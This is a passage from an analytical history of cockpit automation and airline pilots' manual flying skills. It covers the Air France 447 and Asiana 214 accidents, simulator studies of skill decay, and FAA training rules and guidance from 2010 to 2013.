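| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 | The left airspeed display is correct again and shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb |
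| 2:10:51 | 37,500 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| Soon after 2:11 | 38,000 | The aircraft reaches its highest point |
| 2:11:42 | 35,000 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops after 54 seconds, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:12:02 | About 31,500 | Both pilots say they have no valid displays. About 15 seconds later the pilot flying pushes the nose down and the stall warning returns |
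| 2:13:32 | Approaching 10,000 | The pilot flying remarks on the altitude. Both pilots then move their sidesticks at once |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | The aircraft hits the water |

The climb slowed the aircraft. If thrust only balances drag, gaining a height h reduces the square of the speed by 2gh, where g is the acceleration of gravity. An airliner at Mach 0.8 that climbs 3,000 feet this way loses about a sixth of its speed. Here the thrust was also too low at first, and the drag grew as the nose came up and the air got thinner, so the displayed speed fell by about a third, from 275 to 185 knots.

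The BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. The pilot needed to make small corrections in roll and could have left the pitch almost alone.

In the last recorded second, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute and moving forward over the sea at almost the same speed, 107 knots. It was therefore descending at roughly 45 degrees with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. A pilot who judged by the nose alone could have mistaken this for a climb. No display showed the angle of attack, which would have made the stall obvious.

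The stall warning became misleading after the captain returned. It relies on sensors that measure the angle of attack, and the computers reject their readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. In such a deep stall, the measured speed fell below that figure and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he then pulled the nose up, which silenced it. Anyone judging these inputs by the warning would have concluded that raising the nose was helping and lowering it was not.

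This flaw did not cause the stall, since the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. By the time the warning became misleading, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA thought only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

### Skill, surprise, displays and training

The BEA called the pilot's first inputs abrupt, excessive and unsuited to high altitude, where small movements have large effects. He moved the stick from side to side almost to its stops, and the aircraft climbed at up to about 7,000 feet per minute. His initial pull is fairly easy to understand, since the blocked probes made the altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet, which he may have wanted to regain. But the BEA could not explain why he kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or half-consciously making the climb he had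 wanted to make earlier.

His colleague also failed as a monitor, though not completely. He noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but never gave a target such as a pitch angle. When the nose came down a little, he went back to the failure messages. He could not easily see the other pilot's inputs, because Airbus sidesticks are small and the two do not move together. At 2:11:37 he took control without announcing it, and the other pilot took it back almost at once, also without an announcement.

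Surprise explains part of this. Psychologists distinguish startle, a brief involuntary reaction to something sudden, from surprise, the slower effort to make sense of an unexpected event. The BEA thought both had affected the crew and that any crew would have been surprised at first. The pilots were in a quiet cruise at night when they heard an alarm indicating that the autopilot had disconnected, with no explanation of the cause. They noticed the disconnection before they noticed the loss of airspeed readings.

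The BEA's most important argument is about how surprise affects a safety system that depends on pilots. Designers and regulators had assumed that a crew would steady the aircraft, work out what had failed and then apply the right procedure. On Flight 447 the pilots did not steady the aircraft, and the resulting climb made the failure much harder to diagnose. They never reached the procedure, which called for switching off the flight director and setting a known pitch and thrust. On this flight, the answer to Edwards's question about sudden returns to control was yes.

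The displays made diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message told the crew this. Instead, the crew saw a changing list of consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum. The pilot flying may have feared going too fast. Later he said he had the impression they "have speed", and he reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

The flight director bars disappeared and returned several times. When they returned, it was in a vertical speed mode that called for a climb, at 6,000 feet per minute at one point and 1,400 later. They were commanding nose-up when the stall warning began. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them without noticing the mode change, so mode confusion may have played a part even with the autopilot off.

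An altitude alert had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. According to research the BEA cites, people under a heavy workload tend to trust what they see over what they hear. No separate visual signal confirmed the stall. The pilot flying lacked the cue of a nose that drops as the aircraft slows, because the A330 still trimmed itself in alternate law. Its stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute.

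In training, neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is much larger, and had known the warning was coming. Their last simulator session on unreliable airspeed had not included the many messages they saw over the Atlantic. Regular flights gave them little practice either. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. An internal Air France review had already found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had come straight from flying school, handled aircraft poorly.

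The BEA did not say how much each of these contributed, but its human factors group considered whether another crew would have done the same. It concluded that many crews would probably also have been surprised, disregarded the first brief stall warnings and failed to use the procedure. The long climb was far more unusual. The pilots caused it themselves, in an aircraft that responded correctly to their inputs, which suggests a weakness in basic flying. Better displays might have helped them correct that weakness, but the displays they had did not create it.

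### Asiana 214

On Air France 447 the automation disconnected and an alarm alerted the pilots that they were in control. On 6 July 2013, by contrast, the crew of Asiana Flight 214 mistakenly thought that an automatic system, which was still connected, was controlling their speed. Their Boeing 777 was arriving in San Francisco from Seoul on a visual approach, in which pilots judge their path mainly by looking at the runway. The pilot flying was new to the 777, and an instructor was monitoring him.

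The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes an approach that went wrong after a controller asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the normal three-degree path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a go-around, and because the aircraft was already lower, it began to climb.

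The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it stays connected but leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. HOLD is useful for setting thrust by hand, but it does not control speed. Neither pilot noticed the change, nor did a third pilot observing from behind them.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed, and that a protection known as "wake-up" would in any case add power if the aircraft got too slow. But the autothrottle was still connected in HOLD, a mode in which wake-up did not work. According to Informa Markets, wake-up would have applied thrust if the pilots had disconnected the autothrottle completely. Neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training explained this. NTSB investigator Bramble, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that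 other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their understanding of the autothrottle.

Turning off both flight directors together would have corrected the problem by returning the autothrottle to speed control, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of doing this on visual approaches, but on this flight the two were never off at the same time.

At 500 feet the aircraft was only slightly high and at its target speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing rapidly with the engines at idle. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when the approach needed about 700. Asiana's rules required a go-around at this point, but the crew continued. According to Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, they had 24 seconds after the speed dropped below target to see that the autothrottle was not going to act. The Turkish crew had also had 24 seconds, between passing 144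 knots and the stick shaker activating. At about 200 feet the Asiana pilots realised they were low and slow, but they did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The tail struck the sea wall and broke off. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The 777 gave the pilot flying the cue that the A330 lacked, because 777 pilots have to trim as the speed changes. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the accident, notes that he stopped trimming below 170 knots, so he must have been pulling harder as the aircraft slowed. He was an experienced airline pilot, but the presentation concluded that he lacked critical flying skills.

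The NTSB listed the crew's errors as the probable cause: poor management of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring and a late go-around. Contributing factors included fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. AOPA reported that the equipment had worked as designed. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said "the human must be the boss" even in a highly automated aircraft.

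Asiana blamed the design, arguing that a pilot could reasonably expect a connected autothrottle to protect the speed. According to KQED, American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, and the airline wanted an audible alert when the autothrottle stopped controlling speed. Asiana's argument was strong because Billings had wanted automation to be predictable, and a protection that works when the system is off but not when it is on is very hard to predict. But the design does not excuse three pilots for failing to watch the airspeed, which was on the display in front of them. The NTSB partly agreed with Asiana, and its 27 recommendations included better training on the autothrottle and work on a better low-energy alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014).

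The NTSB also criticised Asiana's policy of "maximum use of automation", under which pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Eastern Air Lines had a similar policy in 1972. The NTSB recommended more manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. But more hand flying would have prepared the Asiana crew for this approach only if they had also switched off the autothrottle, because flying by hand with the autothrottle on gives pilots no practice at controlling speed, the task that went wrong at San Francisco.

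### From four accidents to all pilots

These accidents were weak evidence that airline pilots in general were losing the ability to fly by hand, because investigators study flights that end badly. A crew who lose the autopilot, fly level for a minute and land on time may file a short report or none at all. Most successful takeovers go unnoticed, but the Hudson River ditching, four weeks before the Colgan crash, became famous because the aircraft ended up in a river.

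The BEA made a rough comparison between Air France 447 and 13 other flights on which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft went into alternate law, at least temporarily. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds, more than three times as long as on Flight 447. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their normal limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

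Most crews, then, coped with a failure that the pilots of Flight 447 could not handle. The 13 flights do not give a success rate, because the BEA could study only flights for which it had crew reports and recorded data, and all 13 landed safely. The records contain no sign that any of the crews applied the procedure, and four crews did not correctly identify what had failed. Stall warnings sounded on nine flights, and almost all the crews who heard one thought it surprising or irrelevant. They generally coped by keeping the nose where it had been in cruise or by descending.

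A TAM flight in November 2003, which the BEA considered separately, came closer to disaster. When the A330's autopilot disconnected, both pilots made much the same first mistake as the Air France pilot and pulled the nose up, one of them moving the stick as far as it would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the angle of attack 10 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose firmly down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes.

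Because no earlier event had taken an aircraft far off its path, the airline, Airbus and the authorities regarded the procedure as an adequate safeguard, although crews were not using it. The European regulator had decided not to require replacement of the probes. Air France was replacing them anyway, and had modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

Claims of a general loss of skill also need evidence that pilots used to be better, which none of these investigations could provide. The Air France co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they may never have acquired the skill. The same may be true of the Asiana pilot's skill in visual approaches, for which the NTSB found his training inadequate. Practice alone may restore a skill that has faded, but pilots who never learned it need to be taught.

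The accidents are better evidence of specific gaps than of a trend. One case is enough to show that a licensed crew, trained to the legal standard, could take a flyable airliner outside its limits in less than a minute. The other 13 flights show that neglect of the airspeed procedure went well beyond one crew, and the interviews at Asiana show that misunderstanding of the autothrottle did too. Finding out whether pilots' hand flying had deteriorated required testing pilots who had not crashed.

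## How much skill pilots lose, and which skills

The main studies of airline pilots did not measure the same pilots before and after several years of flying automated airliners, which would be the most direct test of skill loss. The closest equivalent dates from 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard of instrument flying, kept them from flying for four months and retested them. According to the summary in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), pilots who had learned thoroughly could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal readings.

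These results may not apply to airline pilots who use automation, because they still fly and their procedures require them to monitor the computers. Researchers therefore tested working pilots in simulators to see how much skill their ordinary flying preserves.

### Flying without a flight director

Michael Gillen, an A320 captain, reported one of these tests in *Diminishing Skills?* (AeroSafety World, 2010). He tested 30 pilots from US airlines during recurrent simulator training. Without a briefing, they flew five manoeuvres by hand on "raw data", the basic readings of attitude, heading, speed and height. The autothrottle, flight director and map display were off. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate and 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

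| Manoeuvre | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Takeoff | 3.2 |
| Missed approach | 3.1 |
| Engine failure at the speed where the takeoff has to continue | 3.0 |
| Instrument landing system approach | 3.0 |
| Holding pattern | 2.4 |

The pilots had expected to do better. All of them agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. Eighty percent strongly agreed that they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet, but the survey did not record whether they had the flight director on. A pilot who follows its bars gets practice at moving the controls but very little at choosing the pitch and bank. The holding pattern, which pilots hardly ever fly on raw data, got the lowest grade.

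Gillen concluded that skills had declined through disuse. That is plausible, and 79% of the pilots agreed at least somewhat that their own had, but the grades can't establish a decline because nobody had graded these pilots earlier in their careers. The study's only comparison relevant to practice was between narrowbody and widebody pilots. The two groups got similar grades, although narrowbody pilots may make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings in the flying time in which a widebody pilot makes two. With only 18 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, the test could reliably detect only a large difference, about one standard deviation.

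A certificate is also weak evidence that a pilot ever met the standard under these conditions. A 2016 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, found that the official tests of manual flying allowed varying levels of automation. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of an error. Some of Gillen's pilots may therefore have lost a skill, while others had seldom needed it in an airliner.

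The grades are a poor guide to pilots' general competence. Gillen wrote in the thesis behind the article, *Degradation of Piloting Skills* (2008), that he had tested a small part of piloting and that professional pilots' overall flying skills remained "both safe and highly competent". At one airline in his study, two instrument failures in ten years were serious enough to require raw-data flying, and both crews landed safely.

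### Last month's practice against a career's experience

Matthew Ebbatson, a researcher at Cranfield University, began his doctoral thesis with a case in which raw-data skill mattered. An Airbus A321 was returning to East Midlands airport in England in fairly good weather, and its crew flew the approach by hand, with the autothrust off and the flight director on. They forgot to select approach mode, so the flight director gave no guidance to descend, and the aircraft flew through the glide slope. When they noticed, they turned the flight director off and continued on raw data. They were only slightly high and had enough distance to correct, but the pilot flying could not steady the approach and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily with its nose high and struck its tail on the runway.

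Ebbatson (2009) asked in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* which pilots were likely to have such trouble. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator. They flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The cloud was too low for a landing, so they also had to climb away on one engine. An examiner judged that 78% flew well and rated the other 22% "tolerable", meaning they had not necessarily endangered the aircraft but should not serve as an example to others. A second examiner graded 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on nearly all of them.

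Ebbatson then compared the recorded flights with the pilots' histories. Total flying hours had no measurable connection with performance. Pilots with more hours on older, less automated airliners used the controls somewhat more smoothly, mainly in the missed approach, but did not stay closer to their path or speed. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control. The pilots had flown an average of three such approaches in the month, and some had flown none.

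Ebbatson tested more than 70 measures of performance and found that 12 were connected with recent practice, when about four would be expected by chance. Judging by the probabilities he reports, he used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice than for career experience, which makes the contrast between them look sharper than it was. The airspeed result was the strongest of the 12 and would pass either test. Airspeed was also what went wrong at East Midlands, Amsterdam and San Francisco.

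The pilots had just passed their annual check, in the same simulator session or the one before it, so the sample may have left out the weakest pilots, and the rest had warmed up. That would tend to hide the effects of a lack of practice. But the results could also exaggerate those effects, because pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who do it well may choose to do it more.

A study at another European airline largely avoided this second problem, because the amount of practice depended on whether a pilot flew short or long routes. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 pilots the airline had picked at random for *Flying the Needles* (2016). The pilots flew a ten-minute approach to Munich by hand in gusty wind and low cloud, without the flight director. Autothrust was available, but most turned it off. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar reanalysed the same flights in *Stirring the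 Pot* (2018) and described the four groups of pilots.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Total flying hours | Landings flown in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 39 | 30 | 6 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 28 | 36 | 12 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 43 | 18 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 50 | 24 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

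The pilots' precision followed their number of recent landings. The short-haul pilots flew more precisely, and rank and age made little difference. Most pilots gain experience as the time since their training grows, so it is hard to tell which affects their flying. Between these groups, however, recent practice goes up and down while age and experience only rise. Precision would have gotten steadily worse down the table if it depended mainly on time since flight school, and better if it depended on total hours.

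A cockpit scale shows deviation from the landing beams in "dots", and the licensing limit is one dot. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off the runway centreline and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. The typical long-haul pilot was therefore about twice as far off, but still well inside the limit.

Averages can hide pilots who do much worse. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains went outside the one-dot limit at some point and would have failed that part of a licensing check. Two of the first officers also went outside the limit. With groups this small, that difference could just about be chance, but the captains' overall deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers',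 which is very unlikely to be chance. The ages and hours of these 57 pilots match the larger study so closely that they are probably among its 126 pilots. Their results therefore do not independently confirm it.

### Decay, or different pilots in different aircraft

All of these studies tested each pilot once. They show that pilots with less recent practice fly less precisely. Skill decay would explain this, but so could other differences between the groups.

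The most obvious other explanation for the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots is that they flew different aircraft, the A340 and the A320. The A340 is more than four times as heavy, responds less nimbly and flies its approach about 17 knots faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and pilots have to meet the same limits in both, but nobody has shown that they are equally easy to fly by hand. The long-haul pilots moved the sidestick more, and more often in two directions at once, which Haslbeck and colleagues call "stirring the pot". Pilots who corrected pitch and roll separately tended to stay closer to the radio beams that guide the approach. The researchers could not tell whether the stirring came from lack of practice or from the A340 itself.

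Training may also have affected the results of the comparison of 57 pilots. The captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying. The pilots flew the test in the middle of the night to simulate an early-morning arrival, and that timing may have been harder on captains of 50 than on first officers of 30.

Even so, decay is the best explanation for at least part of the gap. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type of aircraft for the same airline, and those with more recent practice still held their speed more steadily. Permanent differences in ability also don't easily explain the German results. The ages in the table suggest that pilots move from the A320 to the A340 as first officers, return to the A320 as captains and finish on the A340. If most followed this path, the short-haul captains had already spent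 years making two or three landings a month, and recovered their precision once they were landing every other day.

Such a recovery would fit what instructors told Wiener and Curry in 1980 about first officers leaving the L-1011. It would also mean that the loss is real but easy to reverse, at least for pilots who once flew well. Researchers would need to follow the same pilots through a change of fleet to confirm the recovery.

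### Knowing where the aircraft is and what has failed

Casner and colleagues, a NASA-led team, tested other skills alongside hand control. Their 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All 16 had practised raw-data flying thoroughly during their first training. Only two still practised it even occasionally, though 11 sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

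In the first part of the experiment, the pilots followed a route stored in the flight-management computer. They flew an arrival with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand without either. An error meant being more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. On the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 by hand with the autothrottle and flight director, and 7 with all three off. These differences could have been chance, but the 11 misses made the team wonder whether pilots understood the autothrottle when they used it without the autopilot, the combination in use at San Francisco. On the hand-flown approaches, pilots strayed from one of the landing beams on 3 of 64 opportunities, noticed quickly and went around.

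The pilots did worse on the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two ways of flying it by hand. Casner and colleagues still judged that hand control was mostly intact and called the deficiencies "rustiness".

This seems to conflict with the German findings because the studies measured accuracy differently. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured fractions of a dot, while Casner's team ignored any deviation until the needle reached its stop. A long-haul pilot who was half as precise as a short-haul colleague would usually have made no errors by Casner's count. Together, the results suggest that hand flying becomes less accurate fairly soon without practice but usually remains good enough to land the aircraft.

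The same 747 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight-management computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart. Almost all of them could tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble remembering what to do next. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Four did not set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven were wrong about where to abandon the approach. Six then flew the wrong heading away from that point. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error, and none ever practised this kind of navigation at work.

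The team also introduced three instrument faults, after disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Went off altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
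| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument even when a correct one was available on the other side of the cockpit. All five pilots who did not check the second altimeter left their assigned altitude.

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447, except that no airspeed display recovered. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as they should have, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after one or two stall warnings, while the other half each triggered between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling indications in recurrent training did no better than the rest.

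Earlier work by Casner's team offers a possible reason. In 2013 they compared how airline pilots handled abnormal events presented in the predictable way usual in training with how they handled events that came with less warning. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, what pilots learn from scripted events may not carry over well to real flights. When pilots know that a stall is coming, they practice the recovery but not recognizing the stall, which they would have to do if it came unexpectedly.

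Casner told Inside Science, in *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike and tend to stay once a person has learned them well. Keeping track of where the aircraft is and where it should be going, however, requires deliberate thought, and the flight-management computer took over that task. The 1971 pilots had shown the same pattern after four months on the ground.

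It is less clear that automation caused the 747 pilots' difficulties. Nobody knew how well they had navigated by beacon when they were younger, and few pilots would find it easy at an unfamiliar airport. The 747 pilots also worked without real help, because the experimenters had told the copilot not to point out mistakes. On a real flight, a colleague might have mentioned the second altimeter.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots in their study whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots said they were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on raw data. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed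 indicator failed.

The correlation between wandering thoughts and navigation errors was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also run the other way, since a pilot who finds navigation difficult may be less inclined to follow it. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that 16 was a reasonable number for such an expensive experiment. That is fair, but the idea that wandering thoughts lead to navigation errors is still a good hypothesis rather than an established finding.

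Hand skills and thinking skills also overlap. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly a large jet by predicting how it will respond. They know roughly what a given pitch and thrust will produce, so they set them and then make small corrections. A pilot without that mental model has to keep reacting to the instruments. Controlling speed on an approach takes a good deal of prediction, because speed responds slowly to thrust and changes with every movement of the flaps and landing gear. This may be why speed control was the part of hand flying that suffered most from lack of practice in Ebbatson's study.

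### What pilots prevent, and when they hesitate

Simulator tests show what pilots can do when a researcher takes the automation away, but not how often pilots need these skills in service or whether they use them in time. The fullest attempt to answer these questions came from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013). A government-industry safety team and a rulemaking committee advising the FAA had set up the group to update the FAA's 1996 report. Its members came from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, the pilots' union and universities, and included Sarter and Woods.

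The group combined several kinds of evidence because each had different limitations. Accident and major incident reports are detailed but describe only flights that went badly. Confidential reports from pilots cover many more events, but only the ones they chose to report. Observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights see errors that nobody would report, though the crew know they are being watched. The group also interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. It sorted the errors into categories such as manual handling, mode selection and failure to cross-check, and looked at which tended to occur together.

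The group found weaknesses in how pilots prevent and recover from stalls, manage the aircraft's energy and take over manual flying after the automation disconnects. It also found that pilots sometimes made control inputs that did not suit the situation, and that crews had trouble coordinating when control changed hands. The federal auditors later said these weaknesses had led to "increased manual handling errors". The group's own finding is more cautious because it lists vulnerabilities, including in how pilots acquire and keep the skills, without stating that pilots used to be better.

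David McKenney, a United Airlines captain and one of the group's leaders, says in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that the industry now regards abilities that were once "typical" as "basic or reversionary", meaning something to fall back on. Gillen was in effect testing pilots of 2008 on what had been ordinary work for an earlier generation.

The group's first finding was that pilots frequently deal with risks before these become serious, and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". This includes everyday corrections, such as refusing a clearance the aircraft cannot meet or catching a colleague's typing error, as well as responses to equipment failures. The group found that pilots generally managed malfunctions successfully, but it was more concerned about failures for which no checklist existed or the checklist only partly fitted. In those cases,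 a crew has to understand the aircraft well enough to improvise. Casner's pilots had trouble in that situation, when they no longer had the warnings that normally identify the fault.

This finding deserves as much weight as the list of weaknesses, but it is harder to quantify because, as the group noted, very few sources record cases where pilots or controllers overcome a problem. The group could therefore establish that pilots regularly make the system safer and sometimes lack the skills to do so, but not how often either happens.

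The group also reported that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and "may be reluctant to intervene". Strictly, reluctance means that a pilot sees a problem and could take over, but lets the automation continue. Most of the evidence on overreliance concerns people who had not recognised the problem. The volunteers in the laboratory work on complacency missed failures because they were looking elsewhere, and the Asiana crew believed that the autothrottle was protecting them. Flight recorder data show what a pilot did and when, but not whether the pilot hesitated or failed to notice the problem.

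Some pilots probably do hesitate to turn the automation off. The pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22". If they turned it off, their workload rose and they risked straying outside the airline's limits, but if they left it on, their skills faded. On any single flight, leaving it on is usually safer for the pilot's record and often for the passengers. But pilots who routinely leave it on have had less practice when they later have to take over.

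The auditors visited nine randomly chosen US carriers and found that two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which its own managers said they rarely or never encountered. Air traffic rules also limited hand flying. Above 29,000 feet, airlines required pilots to use the autopilot so that aircraft could fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, which left pilots almost no chance to practise hand flying at the heights where the Air France crew lost control.

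Even the FAA was unsure how much airline pilots still flew by hand. Its senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had examined their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot.

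## Rules and guidance to restore manual flying, 2010 to 2026

In the years after the Colgan crash, the FAA tried to get airline pilots to fly by hand more often and better, although it did not know how much they were already doing it. It has mostly used rules, which airlines must follow, for what pilots practise in simulators, and guidance, which is voluntary, for what they do with passengers aboard.

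### The 2010 law

In August 2010 the U.S. Congress passed the *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010*. The act required the FAA to make airlines train every pilot to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls and upsets. It defines an upset as an unusual aircraft attitude. Airlines would also have to give extra training to pilots who had failed tests or performed poorly.

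Congress gave the FAA 36 months to issue rules on stall and upset training, and 14 months to finish a general overhaul of airline training that the agency had proposed in January 2009, a month before the Colgan Air crash. The FAA published a final rule in November 2013, three months late on stalls and upsets and two years late on the overhaul, most of which it postponed.

The section on stalls and upsets deals with the kind of emergency that killed the people on the Colgan flight, a crash in which automation played little part. The section does not mention automation or require pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

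The act also led to a higher entry standard. Since 2013 first officers at US airlines have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did, and even its restricted form requires at least 750 flying hours. The Inspector General's *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022) reports that 18 of 29 countries surveyed accept a licence that lets a first officer start with only 240 hours. The US standard gives future airline pilots more time in simpler aircraft, which partly addresses Edwards's worry about pilots without that background. It does less for skills that fade later, since total flying hours had no measurable connection with hand flying in Ebbatson's study.

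### The alert and the training rule of 2013

In January 2013, the FAA made its first direct appeal for more hand flying in a short safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. According to the alert, a recent analysis of accidents, incidents and normal flights had found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert gives no figures and does not name the analysis, so the increase is hard to check. The PARC/CAST report later that year was more cautious.

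In the alert, the FAA asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when workload was low and they were outside the high-altitude airspace that requires an autopilot. It also noted that pilots on long-haul flights with extra crew share few takeoffs and landings. Airlines did not have to follow this advice, and three years later federal auditors found that the FAA had not checked whether they had.

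The FAA's binding training rule of November 2013, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, made airlines add the following exercises to pilots' simulator training, both when they qualify on an aircraft and in their recurrent sessions. The right-hand column lists cases from earlier in this history in which pilots had similar trouble.

| Exercise | What pilots practise | Earlier case |
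|---|---|---|
| Stall recovery | Responding to a stall, and to the device that pushes the nose down on some aircraft | Colgan 3407 |
| Slow flight by hand | Handling the aircraft just above the speed at which the stall warning sounds | Asiana 214 |
| Unreliable airspeed by hand | Recognising the failure and keeping control | Air France 447 |
| Upset recovery | Returning from an extreme attitude to normal flight | China Airlines 006 |
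| Hand-flown departure and arrival | Following an instrument procedure without the autopilot | Gillen's raw-data tests |
| Bounced landing | Recovering after the aircraft skips off the runway | None |

Pilots also have to study stalls and upsets in the classroom, which adds two hours to qualification training and half an hour to recurrent training. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, ten years and one month after the Colgan crash. In the meantime, the FAA needed new technical standards so that simulators would behave realistically in a full stall or a gusty crosswind.

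The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001 had shown why realism mattered. Shortly after leaving New York, the Airbus A300 flew into another aircraft's wake. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side, the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB found that American's upset training had contributed. A simulator exercise may have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does and taught him to react too aggressively. The 2013 rule therefore requires simulator instructors to learn what simulators can't reproduce.

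The FAA justified the rule with 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new training might have prevented or made less serious. They killed 601 people. Flight 587 accounts for 265 of these deaths, and USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737 whose rudder probably moved the wrong way after a mechanical failure, accounts for another 132. These two accidents caused about two thirds of the deaths, and neither had much to do with pilots losing their skills by relying on an autopilot. Another accident on the list was a takeoff from the wrong runway. The FAA argued that pilots met rare emergencies without preparation, which would have been a good reason for the rule even without autopilots. The rule gives pilots more practice at hand flying, but only in a simulator and for a few specific tasks.

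It also made monitoring the aircraft a legal duty of the pilot who is not flying. Airlines must include monitoring in simulator sessions that represent normal flights, but the FAA declined to make it a separate training exercise and did not require airlines to grade it.

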